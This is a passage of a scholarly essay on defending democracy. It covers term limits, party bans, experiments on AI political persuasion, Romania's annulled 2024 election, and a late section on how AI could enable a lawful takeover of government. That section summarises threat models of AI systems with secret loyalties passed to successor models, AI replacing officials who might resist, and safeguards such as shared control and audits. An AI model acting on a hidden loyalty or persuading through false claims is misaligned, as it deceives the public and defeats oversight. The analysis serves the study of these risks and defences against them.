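El Salvador's constitution had much stronger wording. It prohibited consecutive presidential terms, barred amendments to the rule of alternation in the presidency, and stripped political rights from anyone who promoted re-election. In May 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies took control of the assembly, and on its first day they dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber. Four months later the replacements ruled that Bukele could stand again. He won in 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote.

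The constitution also required two successive assemblies to approve any amendment, with an election in between. Bukele's party won the elections to both assemblies and used the procedure to abolish this requirement in January 2025. The assembly then approved unlimited re-election in a single day, 31 July, by 57 votes to 3.

The way judges were chosen explains more than the wording of the two constitutions, which suggests the opposite results. A Colombian president could nominate only three of the nine constitutional judges, and two other high courts nominated the rest. In El Salvador, a two-thirds majority in the assembly could both elect and dismiss judges. Politics also mattered, because several of Uribe's allies wanted his job, while Bukele had no comparable rivals.

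A court with the power to protect term limits can also remove them. In 2017, a year after Bolivian voters refused to lift term limits, the country's constitutional court ruled that the limits violated the human rights of politicians such as President Evo Morales.

### Impeachment and disqualification

Impeachment can remove a president between elections, but usually only if some of the president's own party agree. After a corruption scandal, South Korea's parliament impeached President Park Geun-hye in December 2016 with 234 of 300 votes. The other parties and independents had 172 seats, so at least 62 votes came from her own party. The Constitutional Court removed her three months later.

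Disqualification has worked best against leaders who had already lost power. In 2020, three years after Rafael Correa stepped down as president, Ecuador's courts convicted him of taking bribes and barred him from politics for 25 years. Brazil's electoral court barred Jair Bolsonaro from office until 2030 for using the presidency to spread false claims about the voting system, but it ruled in June 2023, eight months after voters had defeated him.

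Disqualifying a leader who is still in office can make things worse. In June 1975 an Indian court found that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken electoral law, annulled her election to parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. Within two weeks she had obtained a state of emergency, jailed opposition leaders and censored the press. Parliament then changed the electoral law retroactively, and the Supreme Court cleared her in November.

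In Turkey, disqualification failed to stop Erdoğan and later helped him. A 1998 conviction kept him out of the 2002 election, but his party, the AKP, won two-thirds of the seats without him. As Williamson and colleagues recount, Gül served as prime minister for four months while the party lifted the ban. A Turkish president must have a university degree, and in March 2025 Istanbul University cancelled that of the city's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, Erdoğan's strongest rival. The police detained him the next day.

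### Protecting the court in advance

Because these remedies depend on independent judges, Germany has tried to make its Constitutional Court harder to capture. Until December 2024, most of the rules on the Court's structure were in an ordinary statute, so a simple majority in the Bundestag could have added judges or shortened their terms. The Bundestag then voted 600 to 69 to put the main rules into the Basic Law. Under these rules, the Court has 16 judges in two panels of eight, and each judge serves a single term of 12 years or until age 68, whichever comes first. Changing these rules now requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

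The amendment left the two-thirds majority required to elect judges to the Court in statute, so a simple majority could still abolish that rule and choose the Bundestag's half of the judges alone. But entrenching the rule would also have strengthened any minority that wanted to block appointments. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together won 413 of the 630 seats in 2025, seven short of two-thirds. To get around a blocked appointment, the amendment allows the other chamber to fill a vacancy if the responsible chamber fails to do so in time.

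These protections would be more useful against a government like Poland's after 2015, which had only a simple majority, than against one like Hungary's, which could amend the constitution. Even in Poland, they would not have forced the president to swear in judges or the government to publish their rulings.

Ginsburg and Huq would give the opposition powers such as chairing certain committees and demanding information from the government. Bisarya and Rogers want the opposition to have such powers however few seats it holds, because a party can win a supermajority without wider agreement. They also recommend delays that give the public time to react. Nobody has to identify an enemy of democracy before using these measures. El Salvador's experience suggests that the measures still need protection from a party that wins two elections.

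### Democracies that survived

Williamson and colleagues looked for democracies that had recovered from executive aggrandizement. They used a dataset that scores each country's democracy from 0 to 1 every year and records an episode of decline when the score falls by a total of at least 0.1. Democracy survived only ten of the 75 episodes that began in democracies and had ended by 2022. They then excluded coups, other sudden seizures of power, episodes shorter than three years, and two cases that did not fit their definition, which left five survivals and 28 breakdowns.

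They paired each survivor with the breakdown closest to it in starting year and starting score. South Korea and Hungary, for example, began two years apart with scores of 0.846 and 0.853.

| Survived | Broke down | What happened to the leader in the survivor |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1971–75 | Sri Lanka, 1970–83 | Gandhi called an election and lost |
| Bulgaria, 2001–18 | India, 2000–17 | Boyko Borisov lost office after protests over corruption |
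| Ecuador, 2007–13 | Turkey, 2005–13 | Correa made way for an ally, who reversed his changes |
| South Korea, 2008–14 | Hungary, 2006–18 | Parliament impeached Park |
| Slovenia, 2011–21 | Hungary, 2006–18 | Janez Janša lost an election after scandals and protests |

The leaders of all five surviving democracies made serious mistakes. Corruption or economic mismanagement led to street protests, and the leaders overestimated their popularity and underestimated the institutions that could still check them. Journalists and civil society groups did much to expose the scandals. Where democracy broke down, leaders more often escaped blame by turning voters against minorities or other supposed enemies. A party ban did not decide the outcome in any of the five.

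The study covers nine episodes, and Williamson and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. Matching on date and democracy score does not account for differences in wealth, constitutional rules or the size of the government's majority. The dataset also ends Ecuador's decline in 2013 and South Korea's in 2014, before Correa stepped down and parliament impeached Park, so those events may explain why democracy recovered, but not why it stopped declining.

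A "breakdown" is also not always final. The dataset dates Hungary's to 2018, but Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán in 2026. The count also omits 17 declines that were still under way in 2022 in countries where democracy had not broken down. If democracy survived in all 17 cases, the overall survival rate would rise from 13 to 29 per cent.

Brownlee and Miao (2022) are more optimistic in *Why Democracies Survive*. They conclude that in the century to 2019, democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down, and they credit national wealth and competition between parties. The totals depend heavily on how far a country has to decline before researchers count it as backsliding, because a low threshold includes many mild declines that were never likely to end in autocracy.

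### The case for acting early

Studies of democratic decline cannot count the leaders whom early action kept out of power, so they may underrate militant democracy. Daly and Jones cite the Israeli scholar Raphael Cohen-Almagor, who asks why a state should wait while a dangerous party grows stronger. Israel's experience with Meir Kahane's party Kach, which wanted to expel Arabs, gives his argument some support. Kach won a seat in 1984. The following year parliament allowed the authorities to disqualify racist and antidemocratic candidate lists, and they barred Kach in 1988, when polls suggested it would gain seats. Kach never returned to parliament, but Itamar Ben-Gvir, who had belonged to its youth movement, became minister of national security in 2022. The ban may have protected Israeli politics for 34 years, or it may only have delayed the movement's return.

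Colombia's ruling and Bolsonaro's disqualification are better evidence that law can stop a leader who has already governed. But independent judges made both decisions, and a democracy with independent judges is more likely to survive anyway.

Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing countries where judges narrowly approved a measure against a leader or party with countries where they narrowly refused one, as in the AKP case. The sample would include every attempt to ban a party with a real chance of governing, disqualify a leader or block an extra term. A court that splits six to five is probably not under the government's full control, so both groups would start with some judicial independence.

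The comparison should follow each country for at least ten years, treat a successor party as the same party, and match countries by wealth. It should also separate out the cases that a government brought against its rivals. The main obstacle is that very few courts have come within one vote of closing a governing party.

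## Fascism as emotional technique, and persuasion by AI

Party bans and disqualifications remove politicians from elections but do not affect how they won their supporters. Loewenstein thought fascists had won supporters by arousing emotion and that democrats could not win them back by argument, so the law had to restrict the fascists' methods. AI systems can now change people's political views in conversation. His reasoning might justify restricting these systems too, but only if they persuade as he thought fascists did, by arousing emotion.

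### Why argument would not be enough

Loewenstein chose to see fascism as a technique rather than a great spiritual movement, as liberalism had been a century earlier. Democrats could fight a technique, but resisting a spiritual movement would only make their final defeat worse. Mussolini had marched on Rome before his party had a programme, and Franco was waging war in Spain without a worked-out one. Fascists were specific only when they attacked targets such as parliament, Jews, bankers and chain stores.

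The technique worked on people's feelings. Uniformed marches unsettled middle-class onlookers and gave the marchers a sense of comradeship. Clashes with the state made the marchers feel like martyrs. The organisers planned these effects coolly and did not want the crowd to notice the planning.

Loewenstein thought democrats could not answer fascism with emotional appeals of their own, because constitutional government "can appeal only to reason". In his view, people had grown so used to liberty that few would die for it, and the economic depression hid what democracy had achieved. But fascists in different countries copied one another's methods, so legislators could learn to recognize these methods and outlaw them, from uniforms to private armies.

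The first step is the weakest. Democrats had reason to hope that fascism was a technique, because they could fight a technique, but that is not evidence that it was one. A movement can also have both a doctrine and a technique.

### Fascist ideas and voters' judgment

Loewenstein's article lists the beliefs that fascist movements shared, including hatred of communism, antisemitism (with Italy a partial exception), extreme nationalism and rule by a leader. He called them "surprisingly uniform", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that fascism had no ideology. The Nazis also murdered Jews long after antisemitism could win them any votes.

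*A Democracy Capable of Defending Itself* (Chaguaceda, 2026) defends the idea of fascism as a technique by applying it to present-day populists, who present themselves as democracy's true interpreters and use its laws to undermine it. Movements with different doctrines can use the same technique. But democratic parties also simplify, repeat themselves and appeal to fear or pride, so emotional campaigning alone is not enough to identify an enemy of democracy.

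The theory also seems to treat voters as incapable of judgment. Loewenstein praised the British cabinet and Commons for settling a recent crisis, probably Edward VIII's abdication, by rational means. He wrote that leaving it to the people would have meant using emotional methods, even though elections were perfectly legitimate. In *The European Union as 'Militant Democracy'?*, Larsen finds a similar distrust in Europe's postwar constitutions, which she describes as founded on a "fear of the people".

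One of Loewenstein's examples weakens his argument, because voters who had seen fascism's emotional technique at work rejected it. The Belgian fascist leader Léon Degrelle won 21 seats in 1936 and forced a by-election in Brussels the following April, expecting to show that his support was growing. The prime minister, Paul van Zeeland, stood for the governing parties and beat him heavily.

### Sajó's defence

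András Sajó, a Hungarian constitutional scholar and former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, states the theory more carefully. His *Militant Democracy and Emotional Politics* (Sajo, 2012) describes militant democracy as a set of preventive legal measures against radical emotionalism. These measures may be relevant wherever emotion takes over the political process, so the state does not have to show that a movement is fascist.

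In *From Militant Democracy to the Preventive State?*, Sajó argues that liberal democracy works only where some rational discourse is possible, and he justifies excluding certain groups as a way to keep it possible. He distinguishes people who disagree about policy from those who reject democracy as the way to make decisions. He also warns that measures taken under pressure may themselves undermine democracy.

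This answers part of the objection about voters, because people who are capable of judgment can be unable to use it when they are frightened. But a government can call any angry opposition irrational, and anger is sometimes a reasonable response to what a government does. Sajó's distinction helps only if courts apply it to a movement's aims and conduct rather than its tone.

Dienstbier (2026), in *Democratic self-defence by constitutional integration*, disputes the premise that democracies cannot appeal to emotion. He argues that they can and should build attachment to the constitution through heads of state, elections, rituals and symbols. Unlike a ban, this policy can run continuously and takes away nobody's rights. But it works slowly, and a government hostile to democracy can also use ceremonies and symbols.

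### What makes AI persuasive

The largest experiments on political persuasion by AI come from Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), they had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes.

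The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values moved opinion less than either. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The models that made the most factual claims tended to be the most persuasive, but also less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims when told to use information and 78 per cent otherwise. But another model became no more persuasive when told to invent facts. False claims therefore seem more likely to be a by-product of making many claims quickly than the cause of the persuasion.

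### AI against expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. Three of the experiments concerned British policy questions, and participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The table shows how much opinions changed compared with a non-political chat.

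| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within a single experiment, so AI's score is not necessarily the same in every row. The 56 debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of human persuaders.

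The AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The 2025 study had found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

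### Does the emotional theory target the wrong mechanism?

The best persuaders in these experiments supplied more argument, whereas Loewenstein's theory would predict that they bypass it. A law against emotional manipulation would not have covered most of what changed people's minds.

Loewenstein feared that people would stop listening to arguments. The participants did listen, but it does not follow that they reasoned well. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether each claim added a little weight, whether a longer list was more likely to include the claim that mattered to a particular person, or whether people took a long list as a sign of a strong case. Participants could not check the claims and were poor at noticing false ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner had made things up.

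His theory may fit action better than opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested on 14,779 British adults whether AI could get people to sign real petitions and give money. In the second of their two experiments, a conversation with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 points. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause.

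Fascist marches also turned sympathisers into activists. But emotional appeals did not stand out in the petition experiment either. Helping people plan when and how to act was the most effective single strategy, and a mixture of all the strategies did slightly better. The findings on action weaken the case that information is the whole mechanism, but they do not show that emotion explains the rest.

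### From a conversation to an election

All these participants were paid, and in the comparison with experts the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would give a political chatbot that much attention unprompted. The experiments measured signatures, small donations and agreement with policies, but not votes. A weaker message that reaches millions may therefore matter more in an election than very persuasive conversations with a few thousand people.

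Romania's presidential election of 2024 shows the difference. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had trailed well behind in most polls, won the first round with 23 per cent. He had declared no campaign spending. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, finished second, 2,740 votes ahead of the Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

On 4 December the president declassified intelligence reports on the campaign. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in its last two weeks, and one user who had paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. They also recorded more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems and compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere, but offered little public proof that Russia had directed it. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that tax investigators had traced the funding of one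 TikTok campaign to the National Liberals, a governing party. That campaign had helped Georgescu, but the party denied having meant to promote him.

### The court's reasoning and its critics

The Constitutional Court had confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. Four days later, after second-round voting had begun abroad, it unanimously annulled the whole election. It acted on its own initiative, citing its constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the correct procedure.

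The judges held that undeclared money and the opaque use of digital technology and AI had distorted the vote and undermined the candidates' equality of opportunity. Georgescu's online material had lacked the labels electoral law required, which gave him an advantage over candidates who complied. In Kirchheimer's terms, this breached the formal equal chance, because the same rules had not bound everyone in practice. This is the strongest part of the judgment because it does not depend on whether Georgescu's message was emotional or his opinions were acceptable.

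The judges did not show how many votes the breaches had changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, so the campaign would have had to win him roughly that many to put him in the second round. The persuasion experiments do not show whether it did, because they tested conversations and the campaign relied on short videos. If someone had used chatbots instead, and one conversation in ten had produced a vote, winning those votes would have taken 3.5 million conversations on the eve of the election. A month earlier, if 40 per cent of the effect lasted, it would have taken 8.75 million, in an election with about 9.5 million voters.

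Critics also objected that the judges relied on intelligence reports that Georgescu had no chance to contest. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, without ruling on the Romanian decision, advised that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases, give precise reasons, and not rely on classified intelligence alone. Defenders can reply that waiting for full proof would have let someone who may have won unlawfully take office. Prosecutors did not set out a fuller case for Russian interference until September 2025.

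### The 2025 rerun

In March 2025 the electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. This was a more familiar kind of militant democracy because it excluded a candidate, whereas the annulment had responded to breaches in a campaign and let everyone compete again.

George Simion, another far-right politician, took Georgescu's place and won 41 per cent in the first round on 4 May. The two men had won 37 per cent between them in November. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion in the second round two weeks later by 53.6 per cent to 46.4, on a much higher turnout.

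Support for the far right therefore did not depend on one TikTok campaign, though anger about the annulment may have increased it in May. The result is also evidence that voters can resist such a movement, since a majority rejected Simion after months of argument about these questions. But we cannot infer from it how Georgescu would have done against Lasconi in December.

### Which rules fit which mechanism

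Disclosure rules can expose hidden funding and hidden identities. If the authorities had enforced Romania's labelling and spending rules before the vote, voters and rival parties could have seen who was paying for Georgescu's videos. Disclosure is a weak remedy for persuasion itself, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues note.

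Limits on amplification fit the problem of reach. Platforms can remove networks of fake accounts and stop undeclared paid promotion without judging what the posts say. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, and the European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok eleven days after the annulment. These rules would do much less to limit persuasion by a chatbot that people choose to talk to.

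A ban on manipulation comes closest to what Loewenstein wanted. The EU's AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm. This could cover a system built to deceive voters, but it does not easily cover one that offers 37 mostly accurate claims in favour of a tax, because that is hard to distinguish from well-prepared campaigning.

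Limits on content could make AI's claims more accurate, but they would probably not make it much less persuasive, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Such limits would also require an official to decide which political claims are true, when the government may be a party to the dispute or may itself be using AI to persuade people. A safer rule would require companies to test how often their models make false claims when arguing a political case, and to publish the results.

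The experiments also suggest a rule capping how much and how fast a political chatbot may write. A cap would remove AI's lead over human experts without anyone judging the chatbot's opinions, but voters who wanted a detailed answer would get less information. The cap would also be hard to enforce. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, and a campaign could run such a model on its own computers.

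## Which constitutional defences would reach a lawful AI-enabled takeover?

However a government wins its votes, it needs people to carry out its decisions. Tax officials, prosecutors, police officers and clerks can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist about it. If AI systems did their work, a leader could govern without their agreement, and few constitutions address that possibility.

### Why rulers have needed other people

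In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician backed by rebel troops, occupied Berlin and declared himself chancellor. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike stopped the trains. He gave up within five days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. (Forethought is a research organisation.) They describe three ways it could happen:

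- **Singular loyalty.** A leader replaces staff with AI systems that openly obey one person. Human loyalty has to be earned and can be lost, but a developer can train a system to obey.
- **Secret loyalty.** A system appears to serve an institution but really serves someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. If AI systems also design their successors, they can pass the hidden loyalty on.
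- **Exclusive access.** A few people control far better AI than anyone else. Rising costs may leave only one or two leading developers, and those developers may restrict their most dangerous systems to senior staff.

Openly loyal AI, hidden loyalties and access to stronger AI than outsiders have each make the others easier to achieve. An executive with openly loyal AI researchers could order them to build in hidden loyalties, and outside auditors with weaker AI might not detect those loyalties. The argument depends on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, which was well beyond anything available in April 2025.

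Many of the scenarios are open coups, such as turning autonomous weapons on the government. These are crimes under any constitution, however hard they may be to stop. The lawful route is executive aggrandizement, which Davidson and his colleagues call backsliding. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and AI could supply the labour. Leaders could also use AI to replace officials who might resist, including those in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

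History suggests that the need for human cooperation is a weaker check on a lawful takeover. Officials who had defied Kapp served Hitler thirteen years later, because the president had appointed him and the Reichstag had passed the Enabling Act. But officials can obstruct a lawful takeover without openly defying it. A German civil servant who doubts that an order is lawful has a duty to object to a superior, which creates a record and takes time. Officials can also leak information. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by American legal scholars, notes that the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib became public because government insiders spoke up. It anticipates that AI systems will keep official secrets unless the law requires otherwise.

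### A hypothetical takeover in four steps

Suppose a party wins 51 of the 100 seats in the parliament of a federal republic. It has governed before, left office when it lost, and has never called for an end to elections. The constitution has an eternity clause, allows party bans, and limits the head of government to two terms. The states run their own police. The constitutional court is independent, and a quarter of the deputies can ask it to review a statute.

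**Replacing officials.** A statute could let ministries use AI systems that follow the minister's instructions to decide on benefits, licences and inspections. Ministries could then stop filling vacancies instead of dismissing staff. If 8 per cent of officials left each year, about a third of the posts would be empty after five years, and no official would have a dismissal to challenge in court.

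The opposition can ask the court whether AI systems may exercise public power. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises this question about Australia, whose constitution assumes that the people who receive delegated powers are human. Germany's Basic Law is more explicit. Article 33(4) reserves the regular exercise of sovereign authority, "as a rule", for public servants. But the government can keep a few officials to sign what the systems decide, and the court would then have to determine when an official's signature no longer counts as a decision by that official.

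The government could even claim to be making the administration more democratic. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, notes that the US Supreme Court has justified presidential control of the executive branch partly on the grounds that the whole nation elects the president. On that reasoning, an AI system that applied the president's preferences to every decision would be ideal. Rozenshtein takes this as a reason to reject the unitary executive theory.

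**Centralising enforcement.** A second statute combines the government's databases and gives one national agency the power to penalise every breach they reveal. Until now, agencies could not pursue every case, so they had to choose. Rozenshtein argues that legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor breaches, so full enforcement punishes people more than parliament intended. The government can also pursue its critics first. Each critic has broken a rule, and each would have to prove separately that the government chose them for political reasons.

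Federalism offers some protection, but AI could weaken it. Under Article 87(3) of the Basic Law, the German parliament can create a central federal authority by ordinary statute, but it needs the consent of the states' chamber to create new federal offices at regional or local level. This protected the states as long as running a service nationwide required local staff. An AI system that handled every file centrally would not need them. The states would still have their police, but the central agency could take over much of the states' other work.

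**Drafting laws.** In the hypothetical, the government now uses AI to write its bills, and this part is closest to current practice. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) reports that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates intends to do so nationally, and that the US Department of Transportation is reportedly planning something similar.

Suppose the government introduces 40 bills a month, each 300 pages long. A deputy who reads 40 pages an hour, eight hours a day, for 20 working days gets through 6,400 of the 12,000 pages. The 49 opposition deputies could divide the bills and read about 245 pages each, but they would also need to know how the bills affect one another, and 40 bills make 780 pairs to check. Kolt warns that rules could change too fast for people to know what the law is, which would violate Lon Fuller's principle that law should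 be reasonably stable.

Courts can act quickly when legislators have too little time to study bills. In July 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court stopped the Bundestag from voting that week on a heating law, after an opposition deputy complained that he had too little time to study it. The Bundestag passed the law in September. An order like that delays one bill, and a government attempting a lawful AI-enabled takeover could spread its bills over a longer period.

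**Invoking emergency powers.** A cyberattack then disables the payment system, and the government declares an emergency and rules by decree. Parliament can revoke the decrees by a simple majority, but the government has that majority. Emergencies also do not necessarily end. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force in the United States and finds that American courts usually defer to presidents who invoke national security. He adds that the government's own AI may soon assess the threat.

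The earlier steps make the decrees more effective. In 1932 the commissioners in Prussia took months to replace republican officials and police commanders. In the example, a new instruction reaches every AI-run office on the same day, perhaps before a judge can grant an injunction.

| Defence | Steps that trigger it | Who can use it | How fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party ban | None clearly | The government or either chamber | Over three years in the last German case | The party has no openly anti-democratic aim, and its majority controls most of the applicants |
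| Eternity clause | None | The court, if someone asks | Never comes into play | The government does not amend the constitution |
| Judicial review | All four | Opposition deputies, states, people affected | Days for an injunction, often years for a judgment | Each measure can be defended on its own |
| Federalism | Enforcement, and emergency orders to the police | State governments | At once, where states employ the staff | Central agencies can bypass the states |
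| Term limit | None | Courts or electoral authorities | At the end of the second term | The party's next leader inherits the systems |

Party bans and term limits fail here much as they do against other governments in office. Judicial review is the only defence that covers every step, but judges rely on other people to carry out their rulings. When Poland's government refused to publish judgments, individual officials could still read them and decide whether to obey the court or the government. Officials would not have that choice if an AI system did their work and took instructions only from the minister.

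### What constitutions leave unprotected

A constitution can guarantee a tax office, a minister to run it and a right to appeal against its decisions, but it seldom guarantees that many different people will make those decisions. According to a piece on Executive Functions, a site on presidential power, a US president who could dismiss the head of almost any agency would still struggle to control some three million civilian employees. That limit comes from the size of the workforce and has no legal protection of its own.

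Michaels argues in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers* that when power moved from the American legislature to government agencies in the 1930s and 1940s, a second set of checks grew up inside them, divided among political appointees, an independent civil service and civil society. *Robo-Bureaucrat and the Administrative Separation of Powers* applies this theory to automation and explains that the civil service plays the judiciary's role in this second set of checks. Replacing civil servants with obedient systems would then be the administrative equivalent of abolishing the courts. A judge who accepted this theory could strike down the first statute in the example. But the US Constitution does not mention an independent civil service, and the current Supreme Court favours more presidential control.

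Article 33 of Germany's Basic Law comes closer to protecting the officials themselves, because it also preserves the traditional principles of the professional civil service. Carl Schmitt had wanted to shield the same institution from parliamentary majorities in 1932. But the article does not set the number of officials or specify how decisions must be divided among them, and the eternity clause does not protect it from amendment.

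Having more officials does not always lead to more resistance. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts automatically, using a method that produced many false demands. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that the system kept the cabinet from seeing the harm, and that complaints would have overwhelmed a manual bureaucracy much sooner. That may be true, but other officials went ahead with the scheme even though government lawyers had advised beforehand that the method needed new legislation. Staff are a useful check only if they can refuse or report without losing their jobs and someone outside the ministry listens.

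### Proposals for government AI

**Shared control.** Davidson and his colleagues want several officials to approve orders to large groups of military AI systems, possibly with a judicial veto, so that nobody can direct enough of them to stage a coup. A civilian version could require the minister, the agency head and an official chosen by the opposition to approve any change to an enforcement system's instructions. Davidson and his colleagues also recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would help less if the providers all used the same underlying model, and Kolt expects only a handful of models to underlie most legal AI.

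**Legislative approval.** Rozenshtein suggests that the executive should need Congress's permission to deploy highly capable systems. In the example, the governing party would grant itself permission with its 51 votes. A two-thirds requirement would force it to win over 16 opposition deputies, but it would also let 34 deputies block a system that could make the tax office fairer. As a compromise, a simple majority could approve a system until a few months after the next election, when approval would lapse unless the new parliament voted to renew it.

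**Audit.** Rozenshtein proposes an inspector general for AI, with technical staff and access to classified systems, though he warns that the agencies might capture the office. The Institute for Law & AI lists mass dismissals of inspectors general among the recent strains on American government. Some countries already require impact assessments, public registers and logs for government AI. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) points out that a later government inherits these safeguards and may undermine them, openly or covertly. An auditor would be harder to neutralise if a quarter of deputies could order an inspection and the logs went automatically to an opposition-chaired committee.

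A law can require a human to approve every important decision, but Rozenshtein warns that such approval could become a formality. An official who approves 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the law capped files at 20 a day, the official would have 24 minutes for each and could reasonably be held responsible for the result. The law would also have to protect officials who refuse to sign.

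Staffing rules come closest to filling the gap, because they keep decisions spread among many people. They are also expensive, and they give unelected officials more power to obstruct governments elected to make changes, which is a serious democratic objection. I think the rules can meet most of that objection if they protect officials who refuse unlawful orders but not those who merely dislike a policy, although officials will sometimes claim that a policy they dislike is unlawful.

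In the example, the governing party could repeal any of these rules by ordinary statute. Davidson and his colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but they think some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. For more protection, a country would have to put the main rules into its constitution before such a party won a majority, as Germany did for its Constitutional Court in 2024.

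### The sceptical case

The hypothetical assumes that governments can make AI work on this scale, which they have not yet done. The Institute for Law & AI concedes that AI has yet to transform the executive branch and expects government to keep lagging behind business. The Biden administration disclosed more than 2,000 federal uses of AI, according to Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), but the examples given are damage assessments after disasters and searches for fraudulent billing. Rozenshtein reports that federal uses of generative AI increased ninefold in a year, and that the Defense Department awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025. These figures show rapid growth but not how many decisions AI has taken over from officials.

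Two of his other examples are more relevant. He says 20 people using AI can now do military video analysis that once took 2,000, so a hundredth as many people are in a position to object. In early 2025 the cost-cutting office DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. It later used AI to judge whether their work was essential.

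A system can make a government less accountable without being accurate, as Robodebt did. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across different kinds of regime and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as centralised data and weak oversight, do not depend on accurate or advanced AI. Sceptics who say that AI is too unreliable to govern with have a stronger case against the later steps in the example, because a government that relied on faulty systems to collect taxes and direct the police would soon need its former staff back.

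Dependence on suppliers could restrain a government too, because a company can refuse to let officials misuse its product. Davidson and his colleagues rely on this when they recommend contracts that limit what governments may do with AI. But the Institute for Law & AI also lists attempts by the US government to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against misuse. And Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama 2, because anyone can download and run it. Suppliers may also gain power of their own. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, quotes a Palantir executive's aim of making the company "the US government's central operating system". He fears that states will become mere customers of the firms that run their basic functions. A leader might then need the cooperation of a few executives, whom voters cannot remove, rather than that of thousands of officials.

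Public opinion may slow the government's adoption of AI. In the survey experiments in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who read about efficiency gains from AI in routine tasks trusted government more but felt less in control. Awareness of the risks of delegating decisions to AI increased opposition to wider use, which could help an opposition party campaign against the first statute. Public opposition would matter less later if, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues, a state that no longer needs people's participation has less reason to respond to them, much as oil-rich states can neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need.

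The best reason for doubt is that courts and oppositions can use AI too. Opposition deputies could have a system compare all 780 pairs of bills overnight. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court already uses a program called Victor to classify cases more quickly, as Asia Times (2026) reports, and China's courts use AI to draft documents and sort evidence, though the Chinese example shows that such tools do not make judges independent. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI suggest developing AI for the judiciary faster than for the executive, so that judges can keep up. That would help with the third step in the example and perhaps with injunctions in the fourth. But a faster judgment will achieve little if the only system that can carry it out follows the minister's instructions.

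## AI systems that obey the law, when the law has been captured

An AI system that works for a minister does not have to carry out every order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, and that the law require this above all in sensitive government work. The paper deals mainly with rulers who break the law, but a government that controls parliament and the courts can often make its orders legal before giving them.

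### Duties without rights

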